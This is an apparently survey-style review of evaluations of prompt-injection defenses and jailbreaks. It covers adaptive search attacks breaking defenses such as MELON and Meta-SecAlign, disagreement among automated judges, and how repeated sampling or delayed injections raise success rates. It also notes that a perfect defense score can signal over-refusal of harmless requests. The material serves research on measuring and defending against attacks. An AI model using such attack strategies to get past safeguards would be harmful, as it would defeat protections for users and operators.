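Spotlighting hardly helped here, even against the fixed template, but the retest may not have covered its strongest version. Nasr and colleagues describe the weakest of the three versions that Hines and colleagues presented, which puts special markers around text. Hines and colleagues had advised against it, warning that an attacker who learned the system's instructions could easily get around the markers. They recommended encoding the untrusted text instead, for models that can decode it.

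The template was even less informative with GPT-5 Mini. It never succeeded against that model, with or without an added defense, so a defense that did nothing would have scored a perfect 0%. The search succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with no added defense and 47% of the time with Spotlighting. That drop fits poorly with the conclusion that prompting defenses offer no extra robustness. However, Nasr and colleagues ran the search only once per case, and they say that results vary a lot between runs.

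For MELON, a stronger attack does not explain the whole gap between the original tests and the retest. On Llama-3.3-70B, Zhu and colleagues found that a template succeeded against MELON 0.8% of the time, while Nasr and colleagues found that what appears to be the same template succeeded 23% of the time. Without MELON, the rates were 6% and 35%. The two teams used different sets of cases, 629 in one paper and 80 in the other, but that may not account for such a large difference.

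### A proof that did not cover adaptive attacks

The MELON paper's full title calls the defense "provable", which seems hard to reconcile with a 95% success rate. The proof concerns a version of MELON that makes n runs with the user's request hidden and scores how closely the actions in each match those in the real run. It reports an attack if the average score exceeds a threshold θ. Let μ be the expected score when an attack is present. If the runs are independent and μ is greater than θ, then

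probability of missing the attack ≤ exp(−2n(μ − θ)²).

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, the bound is about 0.0003. But μ depends on the attack, and an adaptive attacker looks for one that makes μ small. Once μ falls below θ, the bound no longer applies, and more runs make a miss more likely because the average settles closer to μ. The proof is therefore compatible with the retest. Zhu and colleagues' experiments also used a single hidden-request run rather than many.

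### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues' public contest drew over 500 participants and offered $20,000 in prizes. Each of its 40 challenges paired an AgentDojo task with a malicious one. Participants could watch the agent's actions and revise their attacks, but did not know whether a defense was present.

Participants and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one participant succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favors the participants because it counts a success by anyone who tried a scenario but gives the search only one run. Only three participants attempted all 29. One succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search.

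The contest also produced a success rate per submission, but the rules make it hard to interpret. Shorter attacks earned more points, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting variations. For four of the six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting than without it, which probably reflects who was submitting and why. MELON is the exception among the five defenses in the contest. The success rate was lower with MELON for five of the six models, and for one version of Gemini-2.5 Pro it fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. People still got past MELON, but it seems to have made successful attacks harder to find.

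### Whether the attackers had too much help

In the retest, Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much computation that would take. They followed a convention in computer security of assuming that attackers know the system's design and have ample resources. Cryptography also relies on attacks requiring a lot of computation, but the amount is beyond the reach of any existing technology, so a defense that can be broken with a day of work on rented computers does not offer the same kind of protection.

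Others consider this the wrong standard for language models. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues that real attackers have limited budgets and choose whatever gives the best return, so a defender should try to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. It proposes measuring an attack's success against the amount of computation used. *Fair ASR* (2026) proposes counting calls to the target model instead, because every attack without access to the model's internals must make such calls and access to the target is limited in practice.

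Knowing how much effort an attack takes would help someone decide whether to use a defense. The argument is weaker as an objection to this retest, because most of the defenses did not take much effort to break. Against Meta-SecAlign, half of the successful searches needed no more than 37 queries. Nasr and colleagues found that the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, out of a maximum of 800.

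Attackers had other advantages that are harder to dismiss. The search used against filters had access to their confidence scores, which a company would have little reason to reveal. The attacks on RPO, StruQ, Circuit Breakers and Data Sentinel used a private model with no safety training, which an ordinary attacker could not easily obtain. The contest participants had neither advantage and still succeeded, but the contest did not include those four defenses.

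Nasr and colleagues partly accept that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers, but this is truer of some filters than others. With Gemini-2.5 Pro, PIGuard reduced the fixed template's success rate from 30% to 0%, which helps if most attackers copy templates. In the same test, PromptGuard and Model Armor reduced it only to 26% and 28%. However, PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

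The retest left out defenses, such as CaMeL, that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted material. In most of the selected scenarios, attacks on these systems must fail because the material cannot change the plan. Nasr and colleagues note that these defenses suit a limited range of tasks, since an agent often needs to read something before it can decide what to do.

### A reply from Meta-SecAlign's developers

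Two of Meta-SecAlign's developers responded with a new defense, *SecPO*. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) accept that adaptive attacks broke Meta-SecAlign and attribute this to two features of its training. The first is that it learned only from simple, fixed injections. For SecPO, a language model searched for stronger injections throughout training, making up to 240 attempts per example. Nasr and colleagues had argued that only this kind of training, which keeps producing new attacks against the current model, had worked for image classifiers.

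The second problem was that Meta-SecAlign's training discouraged the model from drifting too far from the original model's behavior, in order to keep it useful. But the original model often obeyed injections. SecPO changes the standard of comparison. Let x_clean be an input and x_inj the same input with an injection added. An ideal model would ignore the injection and otherwise behave like the original, so for every response y,

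P_ideal(y | x_inj) = P_original(y | x_clean).

The developers can calculate the right-hand side because they add the injections themselves and still have the clean input. Training then keeps the new model's response close to the original model's response to the clean input, not the injected one.

To test the result, Chen and colleagues rebuilt the search used in the 2025 retest, whose code was not public. Their team included Chawin Sitawarin, who had written the original search. They used the same 80 AgentDojo cases and a newer base model, Qwen3.6-27B. The fixed template's success rate fell from 27% against the undefended model to 2% against a version trained with Meta-SecAlign. The search's success rate fell only from 81% to 79%, a difference of two cases. Against SecPO, the template never succeeded and the search succeeded in seven cases, or 8.8%.

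Both changes to the training reduced successful attacks in a test on a different benchmark with a smaller Llama model. The search succeeded 89% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, 29% after training on stronger attacks, and 12% after also changing the standard of comparison. SecPO also raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90. That average excludes spending on failed searches, so it understates what an attacker should expect to pay for each success.

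The 8.8% is still a lower bound on worst-case attack success, and it comes from the defense's own developers. The training attacks and the main test attack were both searches, so the model may have learned to resist searches in particular. Chen and colleagues tested this by training a separate attacker model against SecPO on the other benchmark, and it succeeded within ten attempts only 1.8% of the time. They do not consider prompt injection solved, and they have released the model and a cheaper version of the search that costs under $200 to run on all 80 cases, which should help others look for a better attack.

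A static attack set can be strong. Chen and colleagues also used a fixed set of 1,838 stronger attacks, which succeeded 46% of the time against the Meta-SecAlign version of Qwen and 7.6% of the time against SecPO. That set would have revealed Meta-SecAlign's weakness without any adaptive search, although developers could later train against it as they did against the simpler templates.

### Testing practice in 2026

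Other retests in 2026 found similar gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than non-adaptive ones against every type of defense it tested. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing prompt injection defenses, found the same for nearly all the defenses it tested. It also found that defenses that worked on one benchmark often failed on another.

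As with image classifiers, an adaptive test can be too weak. *PISmith* (2026) tested the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign on 13 benchmarks. Three automated search attacks had average success rates of 11% to 21%. An attacker model trained against the defense averaged 87% with one attempt and 100% within ten. A team that had run only the searches could have reported that the model was fairly robust to adaptive attacks.

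Sometimes the missing attack is of a different kind from those tested. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), the larger Meta-SecAlign model resisted every injection that called for immediate action, but injections meant to take effect after a later user message succeeded in 11.8% of 2,002 trials. By then the injected instruction was part of the conversation's history, a situation the model's training had not covered.

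*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine configurations meant to keep secrets hidden. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary software checked the model's output. This kind of check is promising for secrets that a program can recognize, but a program cannot as easily recognize dangerous advice or an email the user never wanted to send.

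Developers' attitudes to testing have changed more than their practices. *Revisiting JBShield* says that credible safety claims require adaptive evaluation. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which proposes new ways to detect injections, warns that a detector 10% stronger on a fixed benchmark is typically not measurably harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. Yet *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* states that most defense evaluations still used static attack sets in April 2026.

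Some developers now publish strong attacks on their own work. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) presents two trained guardrails and reports that an adaptive search got past them on 94% and 68% of 50 test items. A simpler search, which tried 654 fixed forms of the attack and 30 random variations, got past each on only 8%. The developers had set in advance a target of at most 20% for the second guardrail, so they could have claimed success by reporting only the simpler search.

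Attackers' query budgets still vary widely. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tells the attacker how each defense works but allows only 10 rounds of queries, compared with 800 queries in the 2025 search. Less is known about defenses that control an agent's actions from outside the model, including some that Nasr and colleagues left out. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* set out a protocol for attacking CaMeL and a similar system, Progent, and described it as still unknown whether such defenses would withstand a strong adaptive attack.

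## The same attacks scored by different judges

Few teams that study jailbreaks can pay people to read thousands of responses and decide which ones help with a harmful request, so most use automated judges. Their scores can differ so much that the most successful attack under one judge is the least successful under another.

### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B). They used 50 requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, which made 150 cases per attack. They scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counted a response as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. A classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses gave each response a risk score. The third judge was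 Qwen3-30B, a general language model, which applied written criteria from StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark.

| Attack | Successes by keyword matching | By trained classifier | By StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 144 | 94 | 4 |
| PAIR | 137 | 69 | 31 |
| Rewriting | 132 | 23 | 34 |
| DeepInception | 99 | 0 | 56 |
| GCG | 99 | 32 | 40 |
| AutoDAN | 95 | 10 | 55 |
| PAP | 93 | 10 | 79 |
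| In-context attack | 21 | 2 | 23 |

The attack in the first row translates requests into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. Two judges rank it first and the third ranks it last. To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from Vicuna that went to the classifier. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English, apparently because it took translation to be the task. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as a success. The classifier counted 40 of the 50 responses as successes, so at least 21 of those must have been translations. Under the StrongREJECT criteria, a response with nothing relevant to the request counts as a refusal.

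By those criteria, the attack did worse on Vicuna than no attack. It succeeded on 3 of the 50 requests, while 12 succeeded when sent unchanged in English.

The order of strictness among judges changes from one attack to another, so readers can't simply adjust for the difference. DeepInception, which wraps requests in fiction, had no successes according to the classifier and 56 according to the StrongREJECT criteria, the reverse of the pattern for low-resource languages. Keyword matching is not always the most lenient either. PAP, an attack based on persuasion, had 46 successes out of 50 on Vicuna by keyword matching and 50 by the StrongREJECT criteria. Keyword matching can miss a success because a response can include a phrase from the refusal list and still answer the question.

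The study has no human reference labels, so it shows that the judges disagree but not how often each one is wrong. The three judges also may not have seen the same responses. When an attack produced several responses to a request, a separate program chose one for the classifier, while Qwen3-30B scored them all and kept the highest score. This difference probably does not explain the two largest disagreements. Keeping the highest score should have helped the low-resource attack, but it still had only 4 successes. DeepInception produced one response per request, so there was nothing to choose between.

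The ranking by StrongREJECT criteria has a further weakness because its judge, Qwen3-30B, also helped produce some of the attacks. It wrote the prompts for PAP, which it then ranked first, and guided the search in PAIR. Nguyen and colleagues also ran the experiment only once and say that parts of their scoring code still need checking.

### StrongREJECT and empty jailbreaks

The worry that a "successful" jailbreak might be useless goes back largely to *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly et al., 2024). According to Gao's summary in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), Souly and colleagues found that many attacks with high success rates were "empty", meaning that the model did not refuse but its response had little real content.

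Their criteria therefore ask for more than the absence of a refusal. The judge decides whether the response refuses (r = 1) or not (r = 0), then rates how specific it is (s) and how convincing it is (c), each from 1 to 5. The score is

(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8,

which runs from 0 to 1. Nguyen and colleagues counted a response as a success if its score was above 0.5, so two middling ratings of 3 were not enough.

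These criteria catch a translated request or an evasive answer. They do not test whether the answer is correct, even though a model can write specific, convincing instructions that would never work. A judge who is unsure must give the higher rating.

### How a judge's errors change the success rate

When a judge's error rates are known, their effect on ASR is easy to calculate. Suppose that an attack gets one response per request and that a share a of the attempts truly succeed. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes then contribute TPR × a to the measured rate, and failures contribute FPR × (1 − a), so

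expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

The right-hand side equals FPR + (TPR − FPR) × a. Solving for a gives

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that judge other models, and points out that the raw rate is too high when a is small and too low when a is large.

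The extreme values of a matter most for attack and defense papers. If a defense is perfect, a is 0 and the expected ASR equals the judge's FPR. If an attack always works, a is 1 and the expected ASR equals the judge's TPR. A judge that misses most real successes will therefore produce a low ASR even for a model with no working defense.

Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can also make two equally safe systems look different. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. But it makes different mistakes. On one system its TPR is 0.90 and its FPR 0.30, and on the other they are 0.76 and 0.16. The expected success rates are

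0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46.

The true rate is 0.5 for both systems, but a reader would see a gap of 14 points and conclude that the second system was safer. Reporting the judge's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is the same for both. The correction recovers the true rate, but only if someone has measured the judge's TPR and FPR separately for each system.

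Judges make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges, one based on rules and the other on GPT-4, often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual but safe way of responding for harm. They rarely made that mistake with other models.

The correction needs responses that both people and the judge have labeled. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, it takes about 200 labels to get a confidence interval less than 10 points wide, even with unlimited test data. The correction also becomes unstable as TPR approaches FPR, because the formula then divides by a number near zero.

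Correcting a judge's scores with error rates measured on another model's answers saves labeling, but it can make the scores less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on exam questions, not jailbreaks. On biology questions, one judge had a TPR − FPR of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. When Fiedler used shared error rates to compare the two models, the corrected result in one case favored the wrong model with high confidence.

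### Judges compared with people

Several teams in 2026 measured judges' errors on jailbreak responses. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labeled 330 responses from GPT-4o mini and used them to compare eight judges, five from papers on attacks and three from benchmarks. They left out obvious refusals to keep the test hard.

All eight judges scored the same 330 responses, of which human labelers counted 73, or 22%, as successes. The precision and recall that Huang and colleagues report for each judge imply success rates from 0% to 92%. Precision is the share of a judge's successes that are real, and recall is another name for TPR. The judge at 0% combined refusal keywords with a safety filter and missed every success. The judge at 92%, from the benchmark JailbreakRadar, found 72 of the 73 successes but also counted 233 failures as successes. Four other judges had rates between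 34% and 42%. An attack paper and a defense paper could therefore report nearly opposite results from the same responses.

Gao found a similar spread in 596 responses from HarmBench, another public benchmark. People had judged about 45% of them harmful. Based on Gao's precision and recall figures, the ASR would be about 53% with HarmBench's own classifier as the judge, and about 36%, 8% and 3% with three small general models. The last of these had a recall of 0.059, so it would miss about 94% of successful attacks, and even an undefended model would appear to resist them. Gao did not tune the general models' instructions, and better ones might have raised their recall.

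Gao recommends multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. This removes false positives but does not restore the successes the judge missed, so the result estimates TPR × a rather than the true success rate, a. The corrected ASR is about 44% for the HarmBench classifier, close to the human figure, but under 3% for the judge with a recall of 0.059. Gao acknowledges that the method does not fix low recall. Precision also depends on how many attacks truly succeed, so a precision measured on a strong attack will be too high for a weak one.

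The same written criteria can give different results depending on which model applies them. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini apply the StrongREJECT criteria, and it found only about a quarter of the attacks that had really succeeded. Its F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 37.5%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports an F1 of 85.0% on the same dataset, using a version of Qwen with its refusal training removed. Mu chose that version because a model trained to refuse may refuse to assess harmful text, but other settings also differed between the two tests. So evidence that StrongREJECT worked with its original model does not show that it worked with Qwen3-30B in Nguyen and colleagues' study.

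Huang and colleagues' judge, JailMeter, had an F1 of 93.9% in their own test. In Mu's comparison of six judges, it scored lower than JADES, which scored 89.3%. Mu cautions that the developers of each judge may have built the judge and its accompanying dataset on the same assumptions about what counts as success.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reaches the most pessimistic conclusion, that four common judges do only slightly better than chance. It tested them against 6,642 human labels for responses from four models under five attacks. However, the labels cover only responses that a StrongREJECT classifier had flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so the judges' accuracy on a full set of responses would be higher. The paper also counts 1,437 responses as harmful, which is 22% of the total, but gives the share as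 78%.

Using several judges did not solve the problem. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. Schwinn and colleagues suggest keeping only the 41 requests on which judges are most reliable. This raises average accuracy to 70% but changes what is being estimated, since the requests that are easiest to judge may not be the most dangerous.

Human labels do not settle every disagreement either, because labelers follow different definitions of a successful attack. Huang and colleagues required a complete, clear answer to the original question. Schwinn and colleagues counted partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful, even if the instructions would fail in practice. An incomplete answer could therefore count as a failure in the first dataset and a success in the second, even if no labeler made a mistake.

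Public rankings of commercial models also depend partly on the judge. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) calls a jailbreak "universal" if its ASR exceeds 75% in at least one area, such as chemical weapons. If a judge had a TPR of 70%, even a jailbreak that always worked would have an expected ASR of only 70% and would usually miss the threshold.

### More attempts, more chances for a false success

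A small false positive rate can become a large one when a judge sees many responses to each request and needs to pass only one. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly passes 1% of failed responses. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 50 responses is

1 − 0.99^50 = 39.5%.

An attack that never works would then have an ASR of nearly 40%. Researchers cannot correct a result like this using error rates measured on single responses, so they need to validate the judge on the whole procedure.

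Nguyen and colleagues also sent the 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 unchanged, with no attack. With one response per request, all three judges counted no successes. With 100 responses per request, at their software's default randomness setting, ASR was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the StrongREJECT criteria. They also read the responses informally and estimated about 42%. Some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. If 42% is roughly right, judge error alone doesn't explain the rise from zero, and a single refusal is weak evidence of what the model will do if someone keeps asking.

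Changing how many responses each attack is allowed can reverse their ranking even when the judge stays the same. On Vicuna, judged by the StrongREJECT criteria, the rewriting attack succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses each, while DeepInception succeeded on 32% with one response each. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both attacks up to five responses per request, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. They also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not account for the whole change.

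Judge errors inflate the scores of some attacks more than others. Schwinn and colleagues tested Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one of their comparisons, it had the highest ASR of any attack before they corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterward.

### Whether the answers would work

A response can be detailed and relevant but still wrong. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) built a judge called SEAV that splits a response into steps, checks each one with a web search and checks whether their order is workable. They applied it to multi-step responses that four existing datasets had labeled as successful jailbreaks.

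| Dataset | Earlier successes | Still successes under SEAV | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 25 | 51.0% |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 32 | 34.7% |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 53 | 22.1% |
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 77 | 0% |

These are disagreements between SEAV and the earlier labels, and nobody has independently determined which is right. SEAV also makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues tested it on 154 responses in which models gave deliberately false answers instead of refusing, and it counted 42% of them as successful attacks. Five other judges did worse, at 57% to 96%, with the StrongREJECT criteria the highest. SEAV's figure fell to 18% with a different model and search service, so its results also depend heavily on the model behind it.

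In another test, Wu and colleagues reordered the steps in 137 ordinary how-to guides so that at least one step in each came before something it depended on. Among the guides each judge had originally passed, reordering changed the verdict for only 1.5% under the StrongREJECT criteria, compared with 61% under SEAV. But SEAV can still pass instructions too vague to follow, such as one to use an unnamed solvent.

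Harmful answers are difficult to check, so Nikolić and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers. They trained models to refuse harmless subjects, such as mathematics, and then tested whether jailbroken models still answered correctly. Wu and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 92% in mathematics, which shows that an attack can get past a refusal while damaging the model's ability to help.

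However, correctness is not always the right standard. A model that tries to explain how to make a biological weapon and gets it wrong has still failed to refuse, and a later model might get it right. Wu and colleagues accept this and suggest counting any non-refusal of such requests as a failure. In other cases the text itself does the harm, as with a defamatory letter to someone's employer, which can hurt that person without being accurate.

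Which judge to use therefore depends on the claim. Keyword matching gives a rough estimate of how often a model fails to refuse. The 96% for low-resource languages may be a fair estimate of that, but it is a poor estimate of how often an attacker gets useful help.

### Requests that are not harmful

Even a perfect judge would give a misleading attack success rate if the requests were harmless, as some were in the set of 160 from Chu and colleagues. In some categories, including adult content, models "failed" on 80% or more of the requests without any attack.

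The political category shows how this can distort a conclusion. Chu and colleagues reported that attacks in this category succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban on political activities. But Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one of the ten requests a clear violation, two clearly allowed, and seven borderline. A model that followed the policy exactly would refuse the one and answer the two, so its measured ASR could be anywhere from 20% to 90%, depending on how many borderline requests it answered. A rate just over 80% is therefore compatible with a model that never clearly broke the policy.

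More generally, if a share h of the requests is truly harmful, a model that refuses exactly those requests will have an ASR of 1 − h. It can score lower only by also refusing harmless requests. If 30% of the requests in a set are harmless and a defense paper reports an ASR of 0%, the defended model is over-refusing, although readers will probably take the result as evidence of safety.

Harmful requests can also be repetitive. Nguyen and colleagues used a 50-request subset of AdvBench that earlier researchers had selected to avoid near-duplicates, yet three of the requests concern breaking into government databases and three concern making bombs or other explosives. A model that refuses one request on a topic will probably refuse the others, so these 50 requests provide less evidence than 50 unrelated ones would.

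## One attempt compared with hundreds

One attack can have a much higher success rate than another because it was given more tries, even when every request is harmful and the judge makes no mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues found a clear example in a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which compared their own attack, Generation Exploitation, with an older one called GCG. On Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, the paper reported an ASR of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG.

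A language model picks each word partly at random, and decoding settings such as temperature control how random the choice is. Generation Exploitation collected eight responses under each of 49 decoding settings, or 392 per request, and used a scoring model to select the most harmful one for the judge. GCG spent 500 steps searching for text to add to each request, but the researchers then generated only one response with that text. The 89% therefore estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 responses is harmful, and the 31% how often a single response is.

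These rates can't show which attack is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest trying 392 of the candidate texts from GCG's search, so that GCG also gets 392 responses.

### How success grows with attempts

Suppose that each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p and that no attempt affects another. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The attacker needs only one success, which happens with probability

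1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance that at least one of K = 392 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99^392 = 0.98. An attack that works once in a hundred tries will therefore look almost perfect if a paper reports only whether any of 392 tries worked. If every request were equally easy, Generation Exploitation could have reached 89% with p below 0.006.

Requests are not equally easy, though, and then the average p is not enough to predict the result. Imagine 100 requests with an average p of 0.01. If each has a p of exactly 0.01, about 98 of them will fall within 392 attempts. If one request always works and the other 99 never do, the attacker will succeed on one request however long they keep trying. The correct calculation applies the formula to each request and then averages:

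ASR with K attempts = the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^K over all requests i.

For a given average p, this result is highest when all requests have the same p. Putting the average into the simple formula therefore tends to overestimate success.

The same effect can make a defense look safer than it is. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests on Gemma-2-9B. A defense called SAGE stopped 99.8% of the attempts and a guardrail stopped 95.6%, but SAGE failed at least once on more requests. About 20 attempts got past SAGE, spread over 12 requests, while about 440 got past the guardrail, all on the same 10 requests. With SAGE, the model judges a request and answers it in the same response, so each new attempt gets a new verdict. If a guardrail always gives the same verdict on the same text, an attacker has to change the text to get past it.

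### Decoding settings or extra attempts

Huang's team concluded that some decoding settings make a model more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 100 requests and 49 settings, but collected 49 responses for each request at each setting to separate the effect of the settings from that of retrying. On the 13B model, the success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% under most settings and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose sharply as the settings became more random.

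With little randomness, the model gives almost the same response every time, so p is close to 0 or 1 for most requests and 49 attempts achieve little more than one. More randomness lowered p for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, so the average p barely changed. An attacker who makes 49 attempts will still almost certainly succeed if p falls from 1 to 0.5, but if p rises from 0 to 0.05, the chance of success goes from 0% to 92%.

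Most of the apparent vulnerability on this model thus came from combining random settings with many attempts. The settings alone may matter more on other models. On the smaller 7B version of Llama 2 Chat, the single-attempt rate rose more clearly with temperature.

### Predicting success at larger budgets

Researchers often have to estimate what 1,000 attempts would achieve from a smaller number. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied why this extrapolation is difficult, using data from repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 requests. For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average of that chance across requests usually fell much more slowly, because some requests had tiny success probabilities and still hadn't succeeded after the easy ones had. Llama 3 8B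 was an exception. Every request succeeded against it within the attempt budget, and its average success rate rose faster than the other models' rates.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method. They describe the spread of p across requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. If ASR(n) is the rate at a small budget n, the rate at a larger budget N is approximately

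1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α,

where α is smaller when more requests have a p close to zero. For example, if an attack succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.5, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 87%.

In tests with three attacks, two models and two judges, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the ASR at 1,000. Their forecasts were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. Putting each request's observed success rate into the simple formula gave an average error of 12 points, and every error was an underestimate. That approach assigns zero chance of success to any request with no successes in 100 attempts. But when a request's p is 0.002, an attacker will fail all 100 attempts 82% of the time, and will succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts 86% of the time.

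The forecasts predict the judge's verdicts, so they include any false successes that accumulate over 1,000 responses. At very large budgets, they also depend on very few requests. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that the hardest request in a set eventually determines the shape of the curve.

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts allowed, even when the model, requests and judge stay the same. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters did worse than a trained attacker called ADV-LLM when each had one attempt. By the 15th attempt, the random attack was ahead, and at 1,000 attempts it led by 93% to 75%.

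None of this works for an adaptive attack, which uses each refusal to choose the next attempt. The chance of success may rise as the attacker learns, or fall once the attacker has tried the best ideas. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Adaptive attacks that succeeded usually did so within one or two rounds of revision, so further rounds added few successes.

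Attempts can also be less varied than they look. Zhang and colleagues found that their software had been sending identical text to a model with its randomness turned off, so 100 "attempts" were in effect one attempt repeated. They raised the temperature and reran everything. They now recommend checking how many responses are distinct.

### Resending the request unchanged

If retrying alone raises the success rate, a new jailbreak should have to do better than retrying. Chouldechova and colleagues tested retrying on the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison of jailbreaks. They sent each request unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a temperature of 2.0, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had measured 31% with one response per request. Their best specialized attack, which had about 50 attempts per request, reached 88% on this model, and most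 of the others stayed below 60%.

The 83% and the 88% came from different judges, so the five-point gap means little. The 83% is also a poor measure of danger. Many of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful, and a temperature of 2.0 is extreme (the original Generation Exploitation experiments stopped at 1.0). Output that random can be incoherent, and judges sometimes mistake incoherent text for success. Still, retrying also works at ordinary settings. Nguyen and colleagues got harmful answers by repeating unchanged requests at a temperature of 0.8, a common default.

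Some benchmarks now publish a baseline. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports each ASR beside the rate of unsafe responses to the original requests. It calculates both as shares of responses, so extra attempts do not automatically inflate them. If a paper counts a request as a success when any of K responses is harmful, its baseline also needs K attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting both that baseline and a single-attempt baseline, which would show how much of an attack's success comes from changing the request and how much from asking again.

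### Which attempt budget to use

The right number of attempts to test depends on the attacker's situation. Someone who downloads an open model can retry indefinitely without being banned, so a success rate based on 392 attempts may even be too low. If a company closes an account after three refusals, an attack with p = 0.01 succeeds only about 3% of the time per account, although the attacker may open more accounts.

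Large numbers of attempts are also much easier to detect with ordinary monitoring. *LaCache* (2026) studies attacks on a system that stores a model's answers and reuses them. In one test, each attempt had about a 0.4% chance of success. An attacker would need about 164 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, found by solving 1 − (1 − p)^K = 0.5, where p is the chance of success per attempt and K is the number of attempts.

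A limit on attempts protects some models more than others. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), an automated attack succeeded within ten attempts on 100% of requests to Qwen3-8B and 96% of requests to Llama 3.1 70B. OpenAI's gpt-oss models resisted longer, and most of the attack's gains against them came between 10 and 50 attempts. The paper concludes that limits help stronger models and do little for weaker ones, but this depends on what counts as success. When only the highest harm score counted, the attack succeeded on 36% of requests to Llama 3.1 70B within ten attempts and 90% within 100. A limit of ten would then have prevented most of the worst responses, even from a model the paper treats as weak.

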